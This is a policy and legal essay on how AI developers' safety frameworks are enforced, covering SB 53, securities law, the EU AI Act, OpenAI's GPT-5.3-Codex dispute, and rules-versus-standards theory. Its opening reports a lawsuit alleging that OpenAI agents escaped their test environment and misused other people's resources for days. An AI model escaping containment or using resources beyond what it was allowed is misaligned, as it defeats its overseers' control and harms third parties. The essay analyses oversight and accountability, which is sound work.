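California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, filed in November 2026, uses a statement of this kind. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI had in fact ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and California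 says OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face.

The complaint's first page cites California's unfair competition law, which covers deceptive statements, and its public nuisance law, which covers harm to the public and doesn't require a statement. A separate class action accuses OpenAI of violating a computer-access law (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A company cannot protect itself from nuisance or computer-access claims by making its safety framework vaguer.

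Federal regulators may become involved too. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball noted reports in October that the FTC was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

### Investors and puffery

Companies facing a securities claim often first argue that the statement in question was too general to matter. Lawyers call such statements puffery, and courts dismiss claims about them because a reasonable investor would not pay more for a share after hearing that a company is committed to the highest standards of safety. Nearly every company says something similar, and it is hard to name a fact that would prove it false.

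In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by investors in Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the ethics code the company promoted. The court considered such a code inherently aspirational, so publishing it did not amount to saying that everyone obeyed it. A developer that writes "we aim to" in its framework could use much the same defence.

Specific safety claims carry more legal risk for a company. After an explosion killed 29 people at one of Massey Energy's coal mines in 2010, a federal judge let investors sue over the company's statements about safety, which included published accident rates. Anthropic's promise to keep its classifiers "at least as robust as" the first version can be checked, like an accident rate. If Anthropic told investors that it was keeping the promise when it wasn't, a tester could show that the statement was false.

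Fraud law already covers private companies, but a stock-market listing makes investors' claims easier to bring:

- If a prospectus contains an important misstatement, buyers of the shares can generally sue the company without proving that it knew.
- Courts presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects public information, so investors can sue as a group without each having read the framework.
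- Federal law protects many forecasts that come with adequate warnings, but this protection does not extend to an initial public offering.

According to Duball, Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of greater potential for harm as its models become more autonomous. Such warnings help a company only if they are honest. If a developer says a model could escape from testing when it knows one already has, the warning may mislead.

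A company can be liable for a statement that is literally true but misleading. METR thought that "less than a factor of 2" was a misleading way to describe 1.97. If a listed company used wording like that, investors could argue that it was a half-truth, but they would have to show that the difference mattered to them.

Securities law protects people who lose money on shares, which limits its value for safety. If a company skipped a promised test and released a profitable model a month early, its share price might rise, and investors would then have no loss to sue over unless something went wrong.

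### Laws that give frameworks force

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) avoids most of these difficulties. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish a framework, fails to follow it, or makes a materially misleading statement about following it. The attorney general does not have to show that anyone relied on the framework, lost money or suffered harm. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

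The National Law Review explains that developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish material changes within 30 days. They must also give reasons for the changes. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The duty to disclose changes is weaker than it looks because developers have 30 days after a change to publish it and need not give advance notice. A developer could loosen a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the new wording at the end of the month. It would have to justify the change publicly, but only after making a decision that people might have wanted to contest.

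Private citizens cannot sue a developer for breaking its framework. Staff who assess or manage critical safety incidents can report violations to the attorney general, and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the law protects them from retaliation. If a company retaliates anyway, they can obtain only court orders and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). These employees are important to enforcement because most of the evidence that a company broke its framework is inside the company.

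New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model, while the European Union takes a different approach.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
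| Enforcer | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general, with a new office in the state's financial regulator | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In Europe, the duty to reduce risk comes from the AI Act itself. The code of practice is voluntary, and following it is one way for a company to show that it complies. The Act still applies to Meta, which declined to sign the code in 2025. A company that signs the code and then writes a weak framework could therefore break the law even if it follows that framework perfectly, which would not generally be true in California.

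OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for both sets of laws, gives an idea of what the code involves. At least every 12 months, OpenAI will assess whether the framework is still adequate, and if it finds it has not met its European commitments, it will draft and carry out a plan to fix this. Every six months, it will decide whether to update its report on its most capable models. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes.

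The European fines are also much larger. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, 3% is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum fine.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cyber risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by skipping safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for such a model.

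The disputed clause is in a table that lists thresholds, risks and safeguards side by side. For "large-scale internal deployment" (wide use inside the company) of a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI's instruction is "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research. A sentence in the neighbouring risks column begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

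The Midas Project argues that a High cyber rating is enough to require the safeguards, because the clause that requires them does not mention autonomy. OpenAI holds that the model must also have long-range autonomy. It explained this in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, writing that it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that a High rating was enough.

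OpenAI's reading is more plausible than its timing makes it seem. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard should address a risk in the column beside it. Only one risk in that column concerns a misaligned model, and it involves long-range autonomy.

But another table in the framework gives a report on misalignment safeguards as the potential requirement for a model with long-range autonomy and a High capability in any area. If the cyber clause also applies only to autonomous models, it adds little to that entry, and courts generally avoid readings that make a clause nearly redundant. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written in April 2025, before this model existed, interpreted High cyber capability as "probably" triggering misalignment safeguards. The Midas Project's reading therefore seems more natural, though there was real doubt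 about it.

The choice between the readings probably decides the case. OpenAI conceded in the system card that it reviewed the model's internal activity only after the fact. It wrote that this monitoring did not prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguards report for internal use would require. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would therefore have struggled to show it had complied, at least if its internal use of the model was "large-scale", a term the framework also does not define.

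Even on OpenAI's own reading, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" it, based on indirect tests and its experts' judgement. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this ability, and it described the model's results in simulated attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". In an outside test of multi-stage attacks, however, the model solved none of the challenges.

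OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it applied the safeguards against misuse. It also could not rule out long-range autonomy with any confidence, but it did not apply the safeguards against misalignment. The framework did not specify who had the burden of proof, and this omission helped OpenAI at least as much as the ambiguous clause did.

If this were a contract, a court might resolve the ambiguity against OpenAI, because OpenAI wrote the text. SB 53 has no such rule. It also exempts a company's good-faith statements if they are reasonable in the circumstances, so OpenAI could probably defend its claim that it complied even if a judge later preferred the other reading. That exemption does not cover a failure to follow the framework, but a judge might still hesitate to fine a company for choosing a plausible interpretation.

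No court or regulator has publicly ruled on the dispute. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan reported that in July, after OpenAI's models had operated on their own for days in the Hugging Face attack, the Midas Project argued that the autonomy condition had plainly been met and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI said in February that it would make its meaning more explicit in future versions, but it was still using the same text in September.

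### A "morally binding" pact

In September 2026 the White House announced a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. The companies agreed to adopt controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, to obtain independent audits, and to have an independent board-level committee review reports on their progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

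The pact could still matter in court. If a signatory falsely told customers that independent auditors had checked its controls, regulators could treat this like any other deceptive claim. But when Trump named the agencies that would deal with wrongdoing, he mentioned the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC, which enforces the main federal law on deceptive statements.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the pact "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation. One advantage of a shared text over six separate frameworks is that no signatory can quietly rewrite it for everyone. But a company that ignored the pact without lying about it would face little legal risk.

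### The penalty for specific promises

SB 53 holds developers to the frameworks they write, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Suppose two companies test their models every month, and both miss May because of a computer failure. The company that promised monthly tests has broken its framework and could be fined up to $1 million, while the one that promised "regular" tests has probably not broken its own, even though its models are no safer.

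Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, so the law enforces only the vague compliance framework.

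OpenAI now has a similar arrangement. Its official framework under SB 53 is the Frontier Governance Framework, which describes the second tier of cyber risk in almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework uses for its High threshold. But it omits the clause at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute and instead says that OpenAI implements "appropriate safety mitigations". If the same dispute arose today, the Midas Project would first have to explain why the attorney general should enforce the Preparedness Framework.

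There are more innocent reasons for keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legally enforceable document. OpenAI points out that its own framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. Separate documents may also protect ambitious promises, because a company that had to put everything in one enforceable text might delete them. SB 53 still limits how far OpenAI and Anthropic can ignore their voluntary policies, because it bans misleading statements, in any document, about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

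The fines are probably too small to worry a company much. Gallagher compares the $1 million maximum with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion, which is like fining someone with $730,000 a single dollar. An investigation is likely to worry a company more, because it can force executives to hand over documents, attract other lawsuits and alarm investors. Investigators can also begin much more easily when the company has made a specific promise.

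A precise promise can leave a company more exposed to enforcement than a vague one. In August 2025, xAI set its limit of 50% on MASK, a test of lying. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. If SB 53 had already been in force, xAI would have had to defend that exception to the attorney general, while a company that had promised only to "take honesty into account" would not have needed an exception.

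Vagueness also has causes other than legal risk. The Joint Commitment carried no fines, but its requirements for outside assessment were broad.

### Would minimum requirements help?

Legislators could stop developers from promising too little by specifying what every framework must contain. SB 53 already does this to some extent by requiring large developers to describe, among other things, how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and manage the risks of internal use. A developer can't leave out a required subject, but it can still be vague, because "we may consult outside experts where appropriate" describes how a company uses outside assessors.

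A more substantive legal requirement would work better. If the law required a test at least every six months, a company could no longer gain by promising "regular" tests, but it could still gain by promising only the minimum. A developer that promised tests every three months and ran them every four would be violating its framework, while a competitor that promised and ran them every six months would be complying despite testing less often.

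If legislators fined companies only for falling below the legal minimum, companies could promise more without risking a fine, but nobody could enforce the extra promises. A reasonable compromise would be to impose smaller fines for breaking the extra promises, or none if the company reported the breach promptly.

The European approach goes further, because a company that writes a weaker framework still has the same duty to reduce risk. A vague framework therefore helps the company less and may even hurt it, since it leaves less evidence that the company took the duty seriously. But "systemic risk" and "acceptable" are also open to interpretation, so the AI Office has to decide what they require of a particular model. It needs enough expertise to challenge a company that knows the model far better.

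Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Gallagher cites, thinks SB 53 is arguably better for not prescribing much, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to write good standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical details, but does not think the job should therefore fall to the companies. In American financial reporting, an independent board of experts writes the accounting standards, and a federal regulator oversees the board. A similar body for AI could revise its minimum requirements as tests improved, and a company could not lower them by editing its own framework. No such body exists yet, and the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 proposed overriding state AI laws without setting a federal minimum for safety frameworks.

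## Rules against standards: when precision helps and when it fails

A legislator who wants AI developers to test their models can write a rule, such as "test every six months", or a standard, such as "test as often as is reasonable". Developers face the same choice when they write their own frameworks. Legal theorists have argued about this choice for decades, and their work helps to explain which parts of a framework can be exact.

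### Why no wording covers every case

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars and buses, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart calls this uncertainty at the edges "open texture" and thinks every general rule has some.

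He gives two reasons: people who write rules cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. Whoever banned vehicles from the park had decided that quiet mattered more than driving, but had never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in a toy car. Better drafting would not have settled the toy car case, because they had not decided it.

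Anthropic had this problem in July 2026. Its threshold for automated AI research included an exact figure, but the company still had to decide whether the threshold covered AI tools that merely restored an earlier pace of progress.

The legal theorist Lon Fuller thought that even the clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. He debated Hart in 1958, in an exchange that *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes as a landmark of modern jurisprudence. Fuller imagined a park that bans vehicles, where local people want to mount a military truck as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the purpose of the ban is not to keep out monuments.

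Hart still thinks that precise rules work well in large areas of life. In some cases, such as killing, one fact nearly always outweighs everything else, so the law can forbid the act and list a few exceptions. In others, such as which side of the road to drive on, people need a clear rule and it hardly matters which one.

A precise rule works well for risk report deadlines, as it does for which side of the road to drive on. Five months might do as well as six, but a fixed date lets everyone see when a report is late. Whether a model "significantly" helps someone build a weapon is harder to settle with a precise rule, as is whether a driver took reasonable care. Hart points out that stopping, looking and listening is normally careful, but not if the driver is taking a man who is bleeding to death to hospital.

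### Following a rule when it gives the wrong answer

Rules also go wrong when their meaning is clear. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) gives the example of a minimum driving age of 16, meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. The limit stops some responsible 15-year-olds from driving and lets some reckless adults drive. Similarly, a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not a bear.

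For Schauer, a rule constrains people only if they treat it as a reason to act even in these awkward cases. If the restaurant's owner admits every dog that seems likely to behave, the sign is just a rule of thumb. Schauer calls a rule "entrenched" when people do not set it aside each time it fits its purpose badly. According to DeCew's review of his book *Playing by the Rules*, Schauer does not regard such rules as defective merely because they cover too much or too little.

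Anthropic's framework has had little entrenchment of this kind. For example, the company dropped its automatic trigger for models that can copy themselves after deciding that the trigger caught too much. That decision may well have been right, but if a developer changes a threshold whenever it dislikes the result, the threshold guides its thinking without limiting what it can do.

Schauer also describes a middle position, "rule-sensitive particularism". People who take it decide each case on its merits, but count the value of having a rule among those merits. Under this approach, a developer could abandon a bad commitment, but only if the benefit outweighed the damage to the credibility of its future promises.

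### What rules and standards cost

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the two by cost. Rules are usually more expensive to write, because someone has to work out the answer in advance. Standards are usually more expensive to use, because people have to work out what the standard requires before they act, and a judge has to do so again afterwards.

Suppose a rule costs $100 to write and $1 each time someone uses it, while a standard costs $20 to write and $5 per use (the figures are invented). After *n* uses, the rule has cost 100 + *n* dollars and the standard 20 + 5*n*. Both totals reach $120 at 20 uses, after which the rule is cheaper.

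The answer changes if the rule goes out of date every 10 uses and somebody has to write a new one for another 100:

| Uses | Rule that lasts | Rule rewritten every 10 uses | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 110 | 70 |
| 20 | 120 | 220 | 120 |
| 50 | 150 | 550 | 270 |
| 100 | 200 | 1,100 | 520 |

The rewritten rule always costs more in total than the standard. In the long run it costs 11 per use, compared with 5 for the standard, and it would have to last for more than 25 uses to be worth writing. But revising a rule is often cheaper than writing a new one. If each revision cost 30, the rule and the standard would have cost the same after 50 uses, and after 100 the rule would have cost 470 and the standard 520.

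AI developers are poorly placed to benefit from rules because they have few models to test and their tests go out of date quickly. If a company uses a threshold four times before it goes out of date, a rule costs 104 and a standard costs 40. But if twelve companies shared the threshold, they would use it 48 times, and a rule would cost 148 and a standard 260. Sharing a rule across the industry could therefore make it worthwhile even if it is too expensive for one company.

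These sums leave out the harm from wrong decisions, which could easily exceed every other cost when a model is dangerous. Kaplow's second point, which bears on that harm, is that people are more likely to follow a rule if they can find out what it requires with little effort than to follow a standard whose content is decided only after they have acted.

### Thirty-one standards and a thousand rules

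Kaplow also distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed the law is. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) compared nursing-home inspections in Australia and the United States and found that detail can defeat its own purpose.

In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another called for a "homelike environment". By 1986 American inspectors had over 500 federal requirements to check, and state rules brought the total to more than a thousand in most states. The Braithwaites expected the Australian standards to be hopelessly inconsistent and were at first embarrassed to describe them to American regulators.

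To test this, they placed an experienced nurse in each of 50 homes while a government team of two or three inspected it. The nurse and the team could not discuss the standards during the visit. Each then rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". For comparison, the Braithwaites used earlier American studies in which two teams had inspected the same homes.

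| Place | Homes | Time between inspections | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (two states) | 50 | None | Same rating for "homelike environment" in 88% of homes; reliability of total scores 0.93, where 1 is perfect |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of the deficiencies |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | The second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first had cited |
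| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month | Both teams cited 8% of the deficiencies |

The gap is smaller than it looks, because the Australian percentage includes cases where both sides found nothing wrong, while the American figures cover only faults. The Australian homes met 18 of the 31 standards on average, so a typical inspector found fault with about 42% of them. If two inspectors agreed on 88% of ratings and their disagreements ran equally in both directions, both would find fault with 36% of the standards and at least one would find fault with 48%. On the American measure, that is an overlap of roughly 75% (36 out of 48).

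The fairest comparison is therefore between 75% in Australia and 58% in New York and Massachusetts, where the two teams also worked at the same time. Australia's figure is still higher, but by much less than the Wisconsin figure suggests.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite also watched 103 inspections in the two countries, which helped them explain the difference. American inspectors could not keep a thousand requirements in mind. They usually decided what was wrong with a home and then searched for a regulation to cite, and one inspector estimated that colleagues used 10% of the state rules repeatedly. Having more rules gave inspectors more discretion, because they could choose one that made the same problem a serious repeat violation or a trivial one.

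Detailed rules were also easier to game. The Braithwaites summarise the managers' attitude as "Give us the rules and we'll play the game". If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, for example, managers could wheel in people who were asleep.

Australian teams could discuss all 31 standards. They listed good and bad points under each one, explained their ratings to the nursing home's managers and returned to hear their response. Homes that caused concern got many more visits. The standards were also familiar, because 93% of the country's directors of nursing had taken a course on them.

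The Braithwaites acknowledge that their samples are small, and they suspect that inspectors from different Australian states would disagree. Inspectors who agree with each other can also miss the same problems. American teams checked how staff gave out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, which Australian visits did not uncover.

The study also does not separate the effect of vague wording from the effect of a short list. In an early Wisconsin trial, teams using 11 criteria reached a reliability of 0.78, far better than inspectors usually managed with the full set of regulations. Thirty-one precise rules might have worked as well as 31 broad standards, or better. The study therefore gives writers of safety frameworks stronger evidence for limiting the number of requirements than for wording them vaguely.

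### Could the same approach work for AI?

Australia's broad standards for nursing homes depended on inspectors who did not work for the homes. AI has only the beginnings of such a system, because neither METR's reviewers nor the embedded evaluators at Anthropic can order a change.

Some dialogue has taken place, but it did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its research threshold. When nursing-home inspectors disagreed about the food, they could ask the residents whether they liked it. People assessing the risk of a biological attack cannot check their judgments this way, because the attack has not happened and there are no victims to interview.

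AI companies also lack repeated cases to learn from. An inspector who has visited dozens of homes learns what colleagues mean by "homelike", but a company may cross its most serious threshold only once, with no earlier case to compare it with.

Some parts of AI safety are much closer to the Australian case. An outside team could talk to many employees to judge whether they feel free to report violations, then return six months later to see whether anything had changed. A broad standard might work better there than a rule about the number of reporting channels.

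The Braithwaites warn that without a community of people who care about the outcome and argue over it, a reliance on standards "will conduce to unchecked domination".

### The dispute over Anthropic's hard commitments

Much of this theory reappears in the dispute over Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise if-then commitments and later led the rewrite, makes an argument close to Hart's. He argues that a company that commits early does so in ignorance, so the commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if the company guessed well, but harder to do the right thing if it guessed badly.

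Karnofsky's main example is security. Many people understood Anthropic's old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached the next level of capability, which the company's leaders thought could well happen within two years. Karnofsky believes Anthropic could have provided that protection only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. He thinks either would have been a bad choice while other developers carried on.

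Karnofsky also thinks the commitment put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments, because everyone involved had a reason to avoid concluding that a model was dangerous if that would force the company to stop. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he says he felt the pressure. The evidence was often weak enough to allow either answer. For example, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could not rule out a danger from biological and chemical weapons. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the danger was high.

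Karnofsky still sees value in some commitments. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak. That work needed help from teams across the company, many of them busy with other work, and a public commitment gave them a reason to cooperate. He concludes that commitments work best when the target is ambitious but achievable.

His examples suggest more strongly that the old policy was too strict than that it was too precise. GovAI notes that the policy never clearly defined the higher standards. The central promise was itself a standard rather than a rule, because Anthropic committed to keeping risks "below acceptable levels" without defining what was acceptable. Not knowing which safeguards a future model will need is a good reason not to specify them in advance, but a much weaker reason to drop the promise to stop if the safeguards prove inadequate. To justify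 dropping that promise, Anthropic needed its separate argument that pausing unilaterally would help less careful rivals.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the GovAI assessment, at first disliked the rewrite but warmed to it after studying it. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, but they still see a loss in dropping the promise to do so. The promise made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and an actual pause would have been a strong signal of danger. They do not expect the same reaction to a report that admits a high risk and then justifies the release.

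They also think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability level. Neither promise requires much knowledge of future models, so uncertainty about the technology cannot explain all of the policy's flexibility.

### Promises that other people relied on

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that dropping the old commitments openly was better than breaking them quietly later. He says that essentially none of the critics want Anthropic to pause purely because it once said it would. He objects that other people had relied on the promise and that Anthropic had benefited from their reliance.

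His best evidence comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them.

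Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thinks that much of the original text, and many of his colleagues' statements about it, showed poor judgement by making the commitments look far more "ironclad" than they proved to be. He still considers the new policy an improvement, because setting sensible thresholds years in advance turned out to be extremely hard.

Karnofsky has replied that he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what, or of who made important plans because of those promises. The policy had also always allowed revisions. That is a fair answer to anyone who claims Anthropic promised never to change the text, but a less convincing one to Habryka, who gives a fairly specific account of what employees told him when he questioned the company's conduct.

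Mowshowitz quotes an observer who noticed that critics of the rewrite tend to talk about broken promises, while its defenders talk about consequences. Schauer's middle position would let them discuss both together. Lost trust is a consequence too, and it makes the next promise less useful. Mowshowitz now wants Anthropic to say it is "intending" to do things rather than "committed" to them. He also uses one of Karnofsky's own arguments to challenge Karnofsky. If legislators find it easiest to require what companies have already committed to, dropping a commitment makes a law less likely.

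Chris Painter of METR, also quoted by Mowshowitz, fears that without fixed thresholds there will be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and never sets off an alarm. A fixed threshold forces a decision at a particular moment, even if it is set in slightly the wrong place. A crude rule may therefore be useful even when a careful judge could do better in each individual case.

### A standard needs someone else to apply it

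Both sides can find support in legal theory, but the theory assumes that an outside body can correct people's judgment, and safety frameworks mostly lack one. Hart says that under the standard of reasonable care, the law leaves people to strike the balance themselves "subject to correction by a court". If a driver thinks it careful to do 70 miles an hour past a school, a court can overrule him.

Suppose a developer promises to keep the risk from its models "acceptably low", then releases one that many experts consider dangerous. If the developer decides what is acceptable, critics will struggle to show that it broke its promise, because the release suggests that it found the risk acceptable. A regulator with the power to make that decision could stop the release under the same wording.

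Without a judge to interpret the text, a rule holds up better than a standard. Anyone who knows that a model scored 60% can see that it exceeded a limit of 50%, whatever the developer thinks. The developer can amend the limit, but only where people can notice. Vague wording is therefore a bigger problem in a company's own framework than in a statute, and the success of "reasonable care" in the courts is a weak argument for "appropriate safeguards" in a framework.

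The same gap underlies Karnofsky's worry about distorted risk assessments. Schauer treats rules largely as a way of allocating power. A speed limit, for example, shifts power from the police officer to whoever set the limit. Anthropic sets its own limits, measures whether it has reached them, and bears the delay if it has. Softening the consequences of an unwelcome finding reduces the pressure on the people making it, but so would giving the decision to someone who doesn't lose from a delay.

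Karnofsky seems to accept much of this for governments. He would recommend a system like the American approval process for medicines, in which a company can choose how to argue that its product is safe, but a regulator has to agree.

### Beginning with principles

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett and colleagues (2024) recommend that legislators combine the two approaches. Legislators would first require developers to follow broad principles, because the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to invent better ones. Regulators would closely supervise how developers apply the principles and urgently build up their own expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific over time.

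Hart describes a similar technique. A legislature may require an industry to charge "a fair rate" or run "a safe system", then hold back penalties until a specialist body has studied the industry and spelled out what these words mean. Kaplow's costs suggest that a regulator should replace a vague standard with a rule once it expects to use the rule often enough before the rule goes out of date, which in the invented example means more than 25 times.

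Anthropic has moved the other way, from lists of required safeguards to broad arguments about risk. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the proposal, since the company may have written its lists before anyone knew enough to write them well. But Schuett and colleagues want a regulator to supervise compliance with the principles, so their case for starting with principles offers little support to a company that supervises itself.

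The regulation of American nursing homes shows how the process can go too far. Braithwaite and Braithwaite describe how owners called broad standards unfair, consumer groups called them unenforceable, and lawyers and scientists wanted tighter definitions. Each time, regulators split a broad standard into several narrower ones. Each change may have seemed reasonable, but together they produced more requirements than any inspector could check. A regulator that turns AI safety principles into rules would also have to delete old rules as it went.

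## Why companies write vague commitments

Companies may keep writing vague commitments because they want to keep their options open, even if vague wording works badly without an outside judge. There are at least three other explanations, and each predicts vague wording in different places.

| Explanation | Where the wording should be vaguest |
|---|---|
| People with different aims have to approve one text | On the subjects they disagree about most |
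| Nobody would believe a precise statement | Where outsiders cannot check it and the company gains by exaggerating |
| The company may not want to keep the promise later | Where keeping it would cost most |
| The authors do not know what they will need to do | Where knowledge is poorest |

### Wording that everyone can sign

In 1984 the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that clarity is not always a sensible goal for an organisation. He thought that "strategic ambiguity", deliberately leaving a message open to several interpretations, helps people with conflicting goals work together, makes change easier and protects people who already hold privileged positions.

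Vague wording can let people who disagree sign the same commitment. For example, a safety researcher might want her company to pause if a model could help terrorists, while a product manager wants to launch on time. Neither would sign the other's preferred text, but both could sign "we will apply appropriate safeguards", because she expects "appropriate" to mean a pause and he expects it to mean a filter. Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara (2023), in *Ambiguity in Organization Theory*, describe a merger in which negotiators removed details from successive drafts of a principle about which services each site would provide, so that people could sign it comfortably.

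Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard may have worked in a similar way. Some staff thought it covered sophisticated insiders and others thought it did not, but both groups could support it until the company had to comply. Nobody has shown that Anthropic chose the wording for this reason. It did not have to, since Eisenberg allowed that people can make use of ambiguity they created by accident.

Later researchers doubted that ambiguity benefits everyone. In a 1996 case study of a small design company, summarised in Institute for PR's *Ambiguous Communication*, Annette Markham questioned whether employees can use the freedom that ambiguity seems to give them when managers have more power. The researcher in the example can interpret "appropriate" however she likes, but the company will act on the chief executive's interpretation.

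Ambiguity can also do more harm in some documents than in others. *The Burden of Ambiguity*, a 2018 study of a cooperative, found that vague job descriptions made key positions dysfunctional and led to a crisis, while vague bylaws allowed the members to reinterpret their goals and make changes they needed to become solvent. If the same holds for AI developers, vague goals in a safety framework would do less harm than vagueness about who has to do what.

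Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) contrast Eisenberg's view with research that treats ambiguity as a lasting problem, hard to fix because nobody knows what needs fixing. The confusion has one advantage for a company, though, because, as Cappellaro and colleagues explain, a vague speaker leaves listeners to supply the meaning and can then reject any interpretation that threatens the speaker.

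### When nobody would believe a precise statement

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker, whether or not they are true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows more than the listener and wants a somewhat different outcome. In this model, the speaker reports only a range that contains the truth.

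In a simple example with invented numbers, a company knows how long it would delay a dangerous model if its safeguards were not ready. Legislators know only that the delay could be anything from 0 to 12 months, with every length equally likely. They want an accurate estimate. The company wants them to overestimate the delay by exactly one month, and it is less satisfied the further their estimate is from that target in either direction.

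Stating an exact length of delay does not work, because the company would keep exaggerating it and legislators would keep discounting it. For example, a company that would delay for six months would say seven. Legislators who expected this would subtract a month, so the company would say eight, and the legislators would then subtract two.

The company can still credibly say whether the delay would be "short" (under four months) or "long" (over four). Legislators estimate two months, the midpoint of 0 and 4, if they hear "short", and eight months if they hear "long".

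| True delay | Estimate the company wants | Error if it says "short" | Error if it says "long" | What it says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 2 | 4 | "Short" |
| 4 months | 5 months | 3 | 3 | Either |
| 5 months | 6 months | 4 | 2 | "Long" |

The company would like to exaggerate by one month, but the only exaggeration available would move the legislators' estimate from two months to eight. That is too much, so the company tells the truth. Nobody lies in this example, and the legislators' estimates are right on average. The company is vague only because nobody would believe a more exact statement.

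The wider the gap between what the two sides want, the less the words convey. If the company wanted legislators to overestimate by two months, "long" would have to cover everything from 2 to 12 months. If it wanted them to overestimate by three months or more, they would learn nothing from either word.

This only partly fits safety frameworks. The model assumes that a company does not want to seem far more careful than it is, perhaps because it would later disappoint people. If every company instead wants to look as careful as possible, all of them will say "long". The model's listeners are also more sceptical than many real ones, since some people believed Anthropic's specific promise to pause.

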